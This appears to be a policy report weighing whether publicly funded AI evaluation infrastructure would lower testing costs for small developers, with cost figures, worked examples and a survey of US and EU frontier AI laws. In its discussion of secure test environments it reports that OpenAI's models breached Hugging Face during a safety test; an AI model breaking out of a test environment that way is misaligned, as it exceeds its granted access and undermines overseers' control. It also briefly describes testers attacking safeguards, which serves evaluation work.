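# Can publicly funded evaluation infrastructure answer the entry-barrier objection to frontier AI testing?

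## What is frontier testing, and why might it keep small developers out?

Frontier testing checks the most capable AI models for severe risks, such as loss of human control, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, either before or after release. Large developers test their own models under safety frameworks they wrote themselves, and government bodies also test some models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, does this testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give CAISI models before release, as the newsletter The Batch reported in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

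Those agreements are voluntary, and some legislators want legal requirements. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators sought a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models.

Critics argue that compulsory testing would keep newcomers out because it would cost large firms little relative to their revenue and small firms a great deal. This is the entry-barrier objection. The small developers in question are companies, universities and non-profit groups that train or substantially modify models with far less money than the largest laboratories have. One reply is that government or a shared fund could pay for test suites, software, computing, expert staff and testing services, and supply them to many developers at once. This report calls that arrangement public evaluation infrastructure.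 Whether it would answer the objection depends partly on what a test consists of.

### The steps of a frontier test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is the most complete public description of industry practice. The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers, so the paper reflects what well-funded firms do.

To design a test, developers and outside experts choose a threat domain, such as biological weapons, and write a scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what that person already knows, which steps the attack requires and where most people would get stuck. The scenario is based on past cases and on expert judgment about what coming models will be able to do.

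Testers then build tasks from the scenario. An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with scoring rules and the software to run them on a model. The simplest suites are benchmarks, which are standard question sets used to compare models. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, which a computer can run and mark quickly. Among the most expensive evaluations are human uplift studies, in which novices attempt a harmless simulation of the attacker's work, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose that 12 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 6 of another 40 succeed without it. The success rate has doubled from 15% to 30%, but luck could easily produce that gap in groups of this size. The same rates in two groups of 100 would be much less likely to arise by luck. A reliable uplift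 study therefore needs many participants, and it also takes a lot of expert time.

The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing power or further training. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, but it may also mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or that the model refused to answer. For this reason, CAISI's agreements cover versions of models with few or no guardrails.

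Next the testers compare the results with a threshold. The developer has named in advance a capability that it would treat as intolerable without protection, such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a biological weapon. The Forum describes three ways to judge whether a model has got there:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that testers have already judged safe.
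- A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back.
- A threat simulation runs large parts of the scenario from end to end, as an uplift study does.

The Forum considers a relative assessment usually sufficient for models behind the frontier. This matters for the entry-barrier objection because many small developers build such models. By the Forum's account, they would often need only this kind of test, which is the cheapest, provided that someone has published results for a comparable model under the same conditions.

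If the model crosses the threshold, testing moves on to safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing a capable model, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. Some developers' frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards, and others call for a second risk assessment with the safeguards switched on. Testers attack the safeguards to see what gets through. Open-weight models do poorly at this step because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, which lets users remove many of the safeguards.

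### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

A fixed cost does not grow with a firm's size or sales. Hiring a test team and building an evaluation suite are fixed costs because a firm with ten customers needs them as much as a firm with ten million. The marginal cost is the cost of testing one more model once the team and the tests exist. It covers the computing for another run, another round of elicitation and, if the risk warrants it, another uplift study.

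If a firm has a fixed testing cost F and a marginal cost m for each model, tests n models a year and has revenue R, testing takes up (F + m × n) / R of its revenue. In an invented example where F is 10 and m is 1, a large firm that tests ten models on revenue of 20,000 spends 20, or 0.1% of its revenue. A small firm that tests one model on revenue of 22 spends 11, or 50%. The large firm also spends less per model, 2 compared with 11, because it spreads fixed costs such as its test team over ten models.

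In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said compliance costs "won't be borne equally by every player in the ecosystem" because a small company has to pull a larger share of its engineers and salespeople away from the product.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford, though. A start-up with no sales may have raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, and testing could cost it little compared with training. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that raising such sums does not mean a start-up can afford what a large firm can, because it needs the money to compete with larger platforms at all. That seems fair, but it does not make testing expensive. The share-of-revenue calculation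 probably exaggerates the burden on a well-funded start-up. It fits better for a university group or a volunteer project that modifies someone else's model on a small budget.

### The objection as an argument

Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Frontier testing has high fixed costs.
2. A legal duty to test puts those costs on newcomers as well as on established firms.
3. Some newcomers who face the costs leave the market or never enter it.
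4. With fewer newcomers, competition weakens and developers release fewer open models.

The conclusion is that compulsory testing protects the largest laboratories, whatever its authors intend.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the kind of test a law requires, because a benchmark comparison and an uplift study differ greatly in price. The second depends on whom the law covers, and legislators can exempt small firms. The third is the hardest to check, because nobody can count the companies that never started. People who make the objection have acknowledged that data are scarce. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write that judges who must weigh the costs of a state AI law against its benefits almost never have the information to do it well. They are writing about constitutional litigation, but the same shortage affects anyone who wants to know how many developers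 a testing rule would deter.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* gives an argument for the fourth premise. The Alliance, a group of companies and universities that favours open AI development, pointed out that small companies often build on open models from large ones. If compliance costs discourage a large company from releasing its model openly, small companies can't build on it. Exempting small firms would not help them, because the large company bears those costs.

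### Capture and uselessness are different claims

Two other complaints often accompany the objection, and public funding bears on each of them differently.

Regulatory capture, in the narrow sense, happens when an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to police it. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old US airline regulator, which never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. In the AI debate, people also use the term to claim that large laboratories lobby for safety rules because the rules will hurt their rivals. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) sets the large American laboratories' warnings about risk beside the commercial threat they face from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

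The entry-barrier objection is about costs, so it would hold even if every supporter of testing had pure motives. This separates it from the capture objection, which is about motives and influence. A captured regulator could shut out newcomers even with a free test, by choosing one that suits the incumbents' models. People who fear capture can still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks that AI needs regulating but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the rules.

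The other complaint is that the tests do not work. Elliot Jones, then a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in an August 2024 interview that a question set can show that a model has stored dangerous knowledge (*Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing*, Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024). On whether a person could use that knowledge to cause mass casualties, he said, "I just don't think we have that knowledge at all." Uplift studies are meant to fill this gap, but they cost money. The entry-barrier objection is interesting only if some tests are worth having, because worthless tests would be a bad purchase for the state as well as for a start-up.

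### From SB 1047 to the open-weights letter

The objection took its current form in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take steps against catastrophic misuse, and barred them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to the legislature that compliance burdens have "an outsized impact on these small, resource-constrained teams" (NVCA, 2024). On the same day, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted that the bill would harm universities, the public sector and "little tech", her term for small technology firms (Li, 2024, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*).

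Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, made the sharpest version of this objection. He worried that the bill's oversight board could change the computing threshold for modified models and so bring small teams under the law, and that they would then need auditors and lawyers. "This would lock out many teams that don't have a revenue stream", he wrote in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), thinking chiefly of open-source contributors.

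Defenders of the bill disputed the second premise. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus answered Li that much of the bill applied only to very large models. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* argued that large technology companies opposed the bill, probably because it was aimed squarely at them. Their opposition is evidence against the theory that they wanted the rules in order to hurt competitors. It is weaker evidence against the entry-barrier objection, since a company can oppose a cost that would hurt its smaller rivals more. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a critic of the bill, argued that a fixed computing threshold would soon cover start-ups too, as computing grew cheaper and training more efficient.

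Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his reasons did little to support the entry-barrier objection. His veto message criticised the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" (Newsom, 2024). The bill did not cover smaller, specialised systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A law that followed Newsom's reasoning might well require more small developers to test their systems.

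Critics in 2024 worried about test costs, but much of what they feared was legal risk. Ng wrote about perjury, fines and unpredictable juries, and Li wrote about liability for other people's misuse and a compulsory "kill switch". The legislature eased some of these risks. A 2024 essay in TIME acknowledged that amendments had removed criminal perjury and added cost thresholds, but still predicted damage to open source and competition.

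By 2026 the argument had moved to federal testing. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, The Batch's May commentary on CAISI's new agreements, welcomed a standard battery of tests but argued that the market should produce it. It said compulsory government tests would slow American developers down and might "help them thwart open-source competitors through regulatory capture". Both could happen if the same firms lost ground to foreign rivals and gained it over domestic ones. The commentary names capture as the mechanism but does not discuss costs.

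Two documents from July 2026 are even further from the original objection. *Model Panic* (2026), Mark Dalton's commentary for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists "regimes that favor incumbent companies" among the policies that drive users towards Chinese models. It mainly criticises export controls and restricted access, and does not mention testing costs. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, warns against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition". Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, so it is hard to read as a protest by small firms against large ones. The letter also praises "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", so its signatories object to bans on open models rather than to testing.

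The clearest remaining version of the cost argument is in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, an undated conversation from 2026 between McCune and Perault, colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz. They regard compulsory safety reports as a barrier because the companies with the most lawyers can comply most easily. They also object to any rule requiring a model to reach a certain score before release, saying, "We hear that as licensing."

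### What public payment would have to achieve

Several of these critics already ask for something close to public evaluation infrastructure. The signatories of the July letter want policymakers to invest in shared "evaluation frameworks", and Dalton wants investment in "validation infrastructure". Perault describes internal work at Andreessen Horowitz on how to make benchmarking resources available to start-ups at a reasonable cost. Public funding for tests therefore has supporters on both sides, though they disagree about what should follow from a bad result. Such funding would have to meet three conditions to answer the objection.

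Public funding would have to lower the cost enough to answer the objection. If the public paid the whole fixed cost for the invented firms, the small firm's burden would fall from 50% of revenue to about 4.5%, and the large firm's from 0.1% to 0.05%. The small firm's burden would still be about 90 times the large firm's, because the marginal cost also takes a larger share of a small revenue. Free tests wouldn't reduce the cost of the lawyers and auditors in Ng's account. SB 1047 could even have added to developers' costs because, as Ng noted, its oversight board could have charged them fees to cover its own.

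The help would also have to reach the small developers the objection is about. The five companies in CAISI's agreements are among the richest in the industry. An open-source group has less to offer a government tester and may not know whom to contact. One R Street Institute publication quotes an open-source developer as saying that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not meet premarket licensing rules. A programme that served only companies with a government affairs office would not help them.

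The tests would also have to stay sound. A free public suite is easy to use but also easy to cheat on. Jones observed in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that a developer who has the benchmark also has the answers. Government testing teams can keep their tests secret, but they may run short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluation in which the agency could not block a release and developers could ship if it missed its deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would then bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Under such a rule, an underfunded agency would ease the burden on small developers by letting developers of every size release models without a completed evaluation.

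Public funding does not remove the risk of regulatory capture. Perault and McCune expect that if CAISI set a single benchmark with a pass mark, a small group of companies would shape it in their own favour. Perault would prefer many benchmarks, with customers deciding which models they consider safe. Start-ups would then not need one body's approval, but this design would also give up the power to stop a dangerous release, a power the Senate negotiators want.

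## What does testing cost, and which costs can be shared?

Public money can cover the fixed or marginal costs of testing. A government can build a set of biology tasks once and let every developer use it, at about the same cost for fifty developers as for five. If it instead pays for the computing in each test run, its costs grow with the number of models tested. Building shared tests is better value where possible, but the savings depend on which parts of a test are expensive.

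### Tasks and human baselines

The best public cost figures for test design come from biology. In 2025 a group called Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to work with language models or with the internet alone. They spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post by one of its organisers for the evaluation group METR (2026). The models made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks.

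Benchmarks are not always cheaper to build. The same post estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of experts' troubleshooting questions, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks. Developers can reuse a benchmark on each new model, but models now outscore experts on most benchmarks, often within months of publication. Once models score that high, the benchmark no longer helps to rule out danger. Task design is therefore closer to an annual cost than a one-off cost, for governments as well as developers.

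Tasks are still the easiest part to share. METR describes most of the trial's costs as fixed and says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. If five developers had tested their models in one trial and split the $1.9 million, each would have paid $380,000. The actual share would be somewhat higher, because judging each model separately requires a new group of users, and people who have done the tasks once are no longer novices. But the developers could share one laboratory, one ethics approval and one control group working without a model.

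Human baselines can serve many developers too. A baseline is the score that people of known skill reach on the same tasks, and without one it is hard to tell whether a model's score of 40% is alarming. The baseline for RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, used 71 attempts by human experts. The Frontier Model Forum lists the choices that affect a baseline, including how much time people get, what they may look up and whether they get paid for doing well. A public body that settled those choices once would save each developer the expense and make their results comparable.

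Talent may be scarcer than money. METR's post names it as the main barrier to more trials, especially people who can run the operations. If that is right, cash grants to twenty small developers would leave them competing for the same few specialists, whereas one shared team could run tests for all twenty.

The European Commission put shared test design out to tender for €9,080,000, in six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That sum would pay for about five trials like Active Site's. Five lots cover specific risks, including cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The sixth buys software and cloud support for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. The tender notice, the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires risk-modelling workshops, new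 evaluation tools, a reporting template, and red-teaming and uplift studies on demand. The research group FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the weapons lot, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

The Commission's new tools won't automatically reduce a developer's costs. The Commission wants them for enforcing the law and will keep them private. This guards against cheating, but it also means that a start-up can't run the tests itself. The start-up's costs will fall only if the Commission's tests replace some that it would otherwise have to build.

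### Secure test environments

A cyber test needs a system for the model to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began with public "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved on to custom "cyber ranges". These are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools, which the public exercises lack. Designing a range takes skilled work, but evaluators can reuse the finished range for every new model.

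Shared software has already saved researchers much labour. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) presents a common program for running agent benchmarks. The program cut the time needed to set up a benchmark from as much as a week to hours. It also runs tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so evaluations that used to take weeks finish in hours.

Containment is harder to provide for free than the tests themselves. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. If a laboratory of that size can lose control of a test, a small developer takes on a serious risk by running a free cyber suite on its own servers. A government that hosted the tests as well as distributing them would take over the cost of containment.

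Some test materials are expensive and stay useful only for a limited time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, one that required models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy those flaws on the exploit market at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company's cheaper idea was to let its model look for new flaws on the open internet. A public body could buy each flaw once for everyone, but the flaw would lose its value as a test as soon as the software's maker repaired it. Until then, a government that kept it secret would leave the software's users exposed.

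### Elicitation and computing

Developers can share some of the work of elicitation but must repeat the rest for each model. They can share scaffolds, for example, which are the programs that let a model use tools and work through many steps. Choosing a poor scaffold wastes money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected figures for a web-navigation test in which one pairing of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. A public library of scaffolds that work well would help small developers avoid some expensive mistakes.

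Someone has to fit the prompts and tools to each new model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers work closely with the staff who did the model's later training, and that the developer keep a testing-only version that rarely refuses requests. If the model is closed, only the developer can make that version.

Most published figures measure the cost of computing, which has so far been cheap. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for a leaderboard covering nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. The benchmarks tested coding, web navigation, science and customer service, but not weapons or cyberattacks, and the figure excludes salaries. Using data from the same leaderboard, Ndzomga (2026) calculated in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that running one agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800. Repeating tests adds to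 the cost, but agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run can mislead. Hugging Face estimates that running every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

A test of a more dangerous capability costs little more to run. One of AISI's cyber ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, quotes AISI's figures for the best run by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which completed 22 of the 32 steps in about ten hours for about $80. The run used 100 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies price a model's work. Ten such attempts would cost about $800, far less than employing the people who design the range and interpret the results.

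A government can pay for computing, but it can't pay once to cover every developer, because each new model needs its own test runs. Developers and testers can share the results, however. Hugging Face's article describes a laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping tests on the same models, then publish a single score that nobody else can build on. Detailed published results would be especially useful to small developers that only need to know how their model compares with others.

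### Staff time, documentation and delay

Free outside testing still takes up the developer's time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers get from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model before release. During that time the developer has to set up secure access, answer questions and protect its trade secrets. The paper recommends standard terms and a single liaison officer, which would reduce the negotiating, but a small company may still have no staff to spare.

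A public body can supply the form for documentation but not the facts that go in it. The official cost estimates mostly concern this kind of work, but for products other than frontier AI. The EU's AI Act applies its "high-risk" rules to systems such as hiring software, and the Commission's 2021 impact assessment put technical documentation for one such system at €20,000 to €30,000. A quality management system, meaning the written procedures by which a company controls its own work, would add about €330,000. The Commission left this sum out of its estimate of the law's cost because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, its staff said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it and got a much higher total. Mueller's choice seems better for assessing the entry-barrier objection,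 because a newcomer is more likely than an established firm to lack such procedures.

Germany's Federal Statistical Office later estimated that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, and then $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is much closer to frontier testing, but it gives no cost figure and says only that dealing with severe risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

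The fullest attempt at a figure for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a non-profit group that wanted stricter rules. It priced a draft of the AI Act that legislators later changed. For the smallest models it considered, which cost about €61 million to develop, it estimated:

- €362,500 for internal evaluation, by five people over three months at San Francisco salaries;
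- €101,162 for external evaluation;
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

This comes to about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment. For a model costing €2 billion, the total rises only to about €1.4 million, or 0.07%. The Future Society calls these costs negligible, and for firms of that size they probably are. But the share is 19 times as high for the cheaper model, the pattern critics of compulsory testing describe. If a law applied to a €1 million project, the same €824,000 would take up most of its budget. The estimate assumes that the developer already has a red team and pays only for additions to it.

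Public funding might increase the cost of delay. A start-up that spends $3 million a month on staff and computing could lose about that much by waiting a month to sell its new model, which is more than the entire cost of Active Site's trial. Laboratories launched four new frontier models during that trial. METR's post proposes separating the trials from individual releases. Developers would run quick benchmarks on every model, and a shared trial about twice a year would check whether the benchmarks could still be trusted. This would spread the cost and avoid most of the delay. It works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it does not suit open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

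### Cheaper capabilities, dearer tests

Two trends are moving these figures in opposite directions. Any given level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to run. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* puts the fall in price at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. In July 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that near-frontier ability had become two to three times cheaper in eight days, as new models almost matched the leader at much lower prices.

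Testing the leading model keeps getting more expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that early in 2025 Artificial Analysis paid $109 to run its benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1. o1 cost more mainly because it reasons at length before it answers, and so produced eight times as many tokens. In June 2026 a full run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, compared with $2,486 for Anthropic's top model in February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Artificial Analysis changes its mix of tests, so these costs are not for a fixed set of tests. The comparison is still informative, because frontier testers also have to keep replacing easy tests with hard ones.

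By September, a single task in a harder version of the index cost $7.63 to run on Claude Fable 5.1 and $0.25 on GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with a lower score, according to Artificial Analysis. The developer of the weaker model could run the same test for about a thirtieth of the price.

Longer tests matter most in computer security. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. When the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, its results were still improving at 100 million tokens. A tester who stops early to save money may therefore report that a model is safer than it is.

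UK AISI has also measured how token use grows with task length. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task, The Decoder reported. The hour-long task is 60 times longer than the minute-long one but needs about 1,000 times as many tokens. AISI cites METR's estimate that the length of software task that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, which is about a sevenfold increase each year. If tests lengthen at the same rate, one attempt will need very roughly 30 times as many tokens each year as the year before.

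At the price per token of AISI's $80 run, an attempt that used two billion tokens would cost $1,600. Ten such attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $800,000 for one model. Cottier's estimate that thorough and timely evaluation would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year" therefore looks reasonable, although the talk gives no breakdown.

Testers can reduce the computing they use, but the methods for doing so work worst on the tests that matter most. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing for simple question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best reduction is by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ranking models is also easier than finding out whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing, which is what a safety tester needs to know.

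### A worked example

In this illustration, two firms each spend $8 million a year on fixed testing costs, enough for two trials of Active Site's size and a dozen staff at $350,000 each. Each firm also releases two models a year and spends $1 million testing each one, for a total of $10 million per firm. One firm has revenue of $50 million and the other $10 billion. Public funding can cover $6 million of the fixed cost, either for both firms or for the small one alone.

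| | Small firm's share of revenue | Large firm's share of revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public help | 20% | 0.1% | 200 to 1 |
| $6 million covered for both | 8% | 0.04% | 200 to 1 |
| $6 million covered for the small firm only | 8% | 0.1% | 80 to 1 |

Helping both firms cuts the small firm's burden by more than half but leaves the ratio between their burdens at 200 to 1. Any cost that is the same in dollars for both firms produces that ratio, because one has 200 times the revenue of the other, so the ratio is a poor guide to whether a rule keeps newcomers out. It matters more whether the small firm can survive after paying 8% of its revenue, which depends on its profit margin and its investors.

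Helping only the small firm narrows the ratio, but whether it saves public money depends on the form of the help. If the help is a cash grant of $6 million per firm, leaving out the large firm cuts the public cost from $12 million to $6 million. If the help is a suite of tasks that a government has already built, it costs almost nothing to let the large firm use it too, and refusing would only make that firm build its own.

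Both firms also test at the frontier in several areas of risk. A small developer well behind the frontier might need only a relative assessment. At Ndzomga's median of $800, eight repeats of eight agent benchmarks would cost about $6,400, less than a week's pay for the senior researchers in The Future Society's estimate. The developer's testing bill would be modest even without public help, if the law accepts a relative assessment and someone maintains the benchmarks.

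### Paying for tests and paying for safeguards

Safeguards that make a model harder to misuse are a separate cost from the spending described so far, and are much harder to estimate. METR's post says that recent filters for questions about weapons probably took teams of software engineers months to build. The Future Society left most safeguards out of its calculation because large developers already have them, but a newcomer would still have to pay for them.

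Suppose each firm in the example also spends $15 million a year building and maintaining filters and staffing an account-monitoring team. The small firm's total rises to $25 million, or half its revenue. The same $6 million of public help lowers that to 38% of revenue. This cuts the firm's total by about a quarter, compared with three fifths without the safeguard costs. If only the small firm gets the help, the ratio is 152 to 1. Even if the public paid for all testing, the small firm would still spend 30% of its revenue on safeguards.

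Some safeguard spending does not disadvantage small firms in this way. Filters have to check every request, so part of their cost grows with use. If running them cost 2% of revenue, the small firm would pay $1 million and the large one $200 million, and both burdens would rise by two percentage points. The barrier to entry is the cost of building the filters and employing enough people to watch for misuse. A government could perhaps publish a filter for others to adapt, but each developer would have to fit it to its own model, and monitoring accounts requires access to each firm's customer traffic.

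Cheap tests can also lead to expensive safeguards. The Decoder reported that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on AISI's simulated network attack. A developer behind the frontier therefore reaches last year's dangerous level of capability fairly soon. It can then run the comparison cheaply, but the result will show that its model is as capable as one that needed protection. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer can still rely on that result if it adopts safeguards similar to the earlier model's. A free test could therefore increase a small developer's total costs by revealing a duty it would otherwise have missed. This benefits public safety but does not lower the barrier to entry.

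Timing makes this harder for small firms. In its post, METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since an unprepared company may have to postpone its release. A large laboratory can afford this precaution, but the small firm in the example would have to commit $15 million, 30% of its revenue, before it knew whether its model was dangerous.

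## Which developers do current and proposed rules make pay?

In the United States, large companies would pay for most required testing. The three state laws on frontier AI impose their expensive duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and the main proposals in Congress also exempt most small firms. The European Union sets its threshold by computing power alone, so a company with little revenue can fall under the full rules.

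### The state laws

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold alone excludes nearly every small developer from the law's definition. If a processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size would take about 70 million processor-hours and cost about $140 million, far beyond the budget of a university group or a volunteer project.

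Developers above the computing threshold have the full duties only if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers that meet both conditions must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

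A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has far fewer duties and does not have to do any testing. It must publish a short report giving contact details, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A model card, the summary that many developers already publish with a model, is enough if it covers those points. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

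SB 53 does not require large developers to run specific tests either. A developer's framework must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the developer must then follow that framework. The cost of testing therefore depends partly on what each firm promises, and a firm that has just crossed the revenue threshold could promise less than Google does.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version applied to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That test could have covered a start-up that had spent heavily on training but sold little. The final law exempts such a firm from the main duties, and it also exempts academic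 research at New York's accredited colleges and universities. Its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The thresholds are again the same. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and reporting rules, but does not have to test the model.

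The definitions could matter to teams that modify other people's models, because all three laws count the computing for the original training run as well as for later modifications. A group that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model could therefore end up with a model above 10^26 operations after a week's work. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing, which probably excludes the group. The Illinois definition is less clear. Even if it did cover the group, a small team would have to produce only the short report and incident reports, and would not need an audit.

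### The federal proposals and Anthropic's framework

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act. The threshold for its main duties would be $500 million in revenue, the same as in the states, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. Large developers would have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI for twice-yearly audits, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

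The draft's audits would be more demanding than those in Illinois because the auditors would also judge whether a developer's framework provides acceptable protection against catastrophe. A newly covered firm could not keep its costs down by writing an undemanding framework, since the auditor could find it inadequate.

The frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was referred to two House committees the same day, the last action LegiScan lists (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

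The bill changed the June draft's size test. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, a large developer would be one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. A higher tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The $50 million revenue threshold would cover heavily funded start-ups that the June draft would have left out, while the $1 billion spending threshold would exclude ordinary small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill was aimed at a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

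A laboratory with no sales would escape those duties however much it spent, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that would close this gap. It would cover a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train its models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

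Anthropic's proposal would also require more of the firms it covers. They would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months, maintain a security programme and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Developers below the size thresholds would be exempt.

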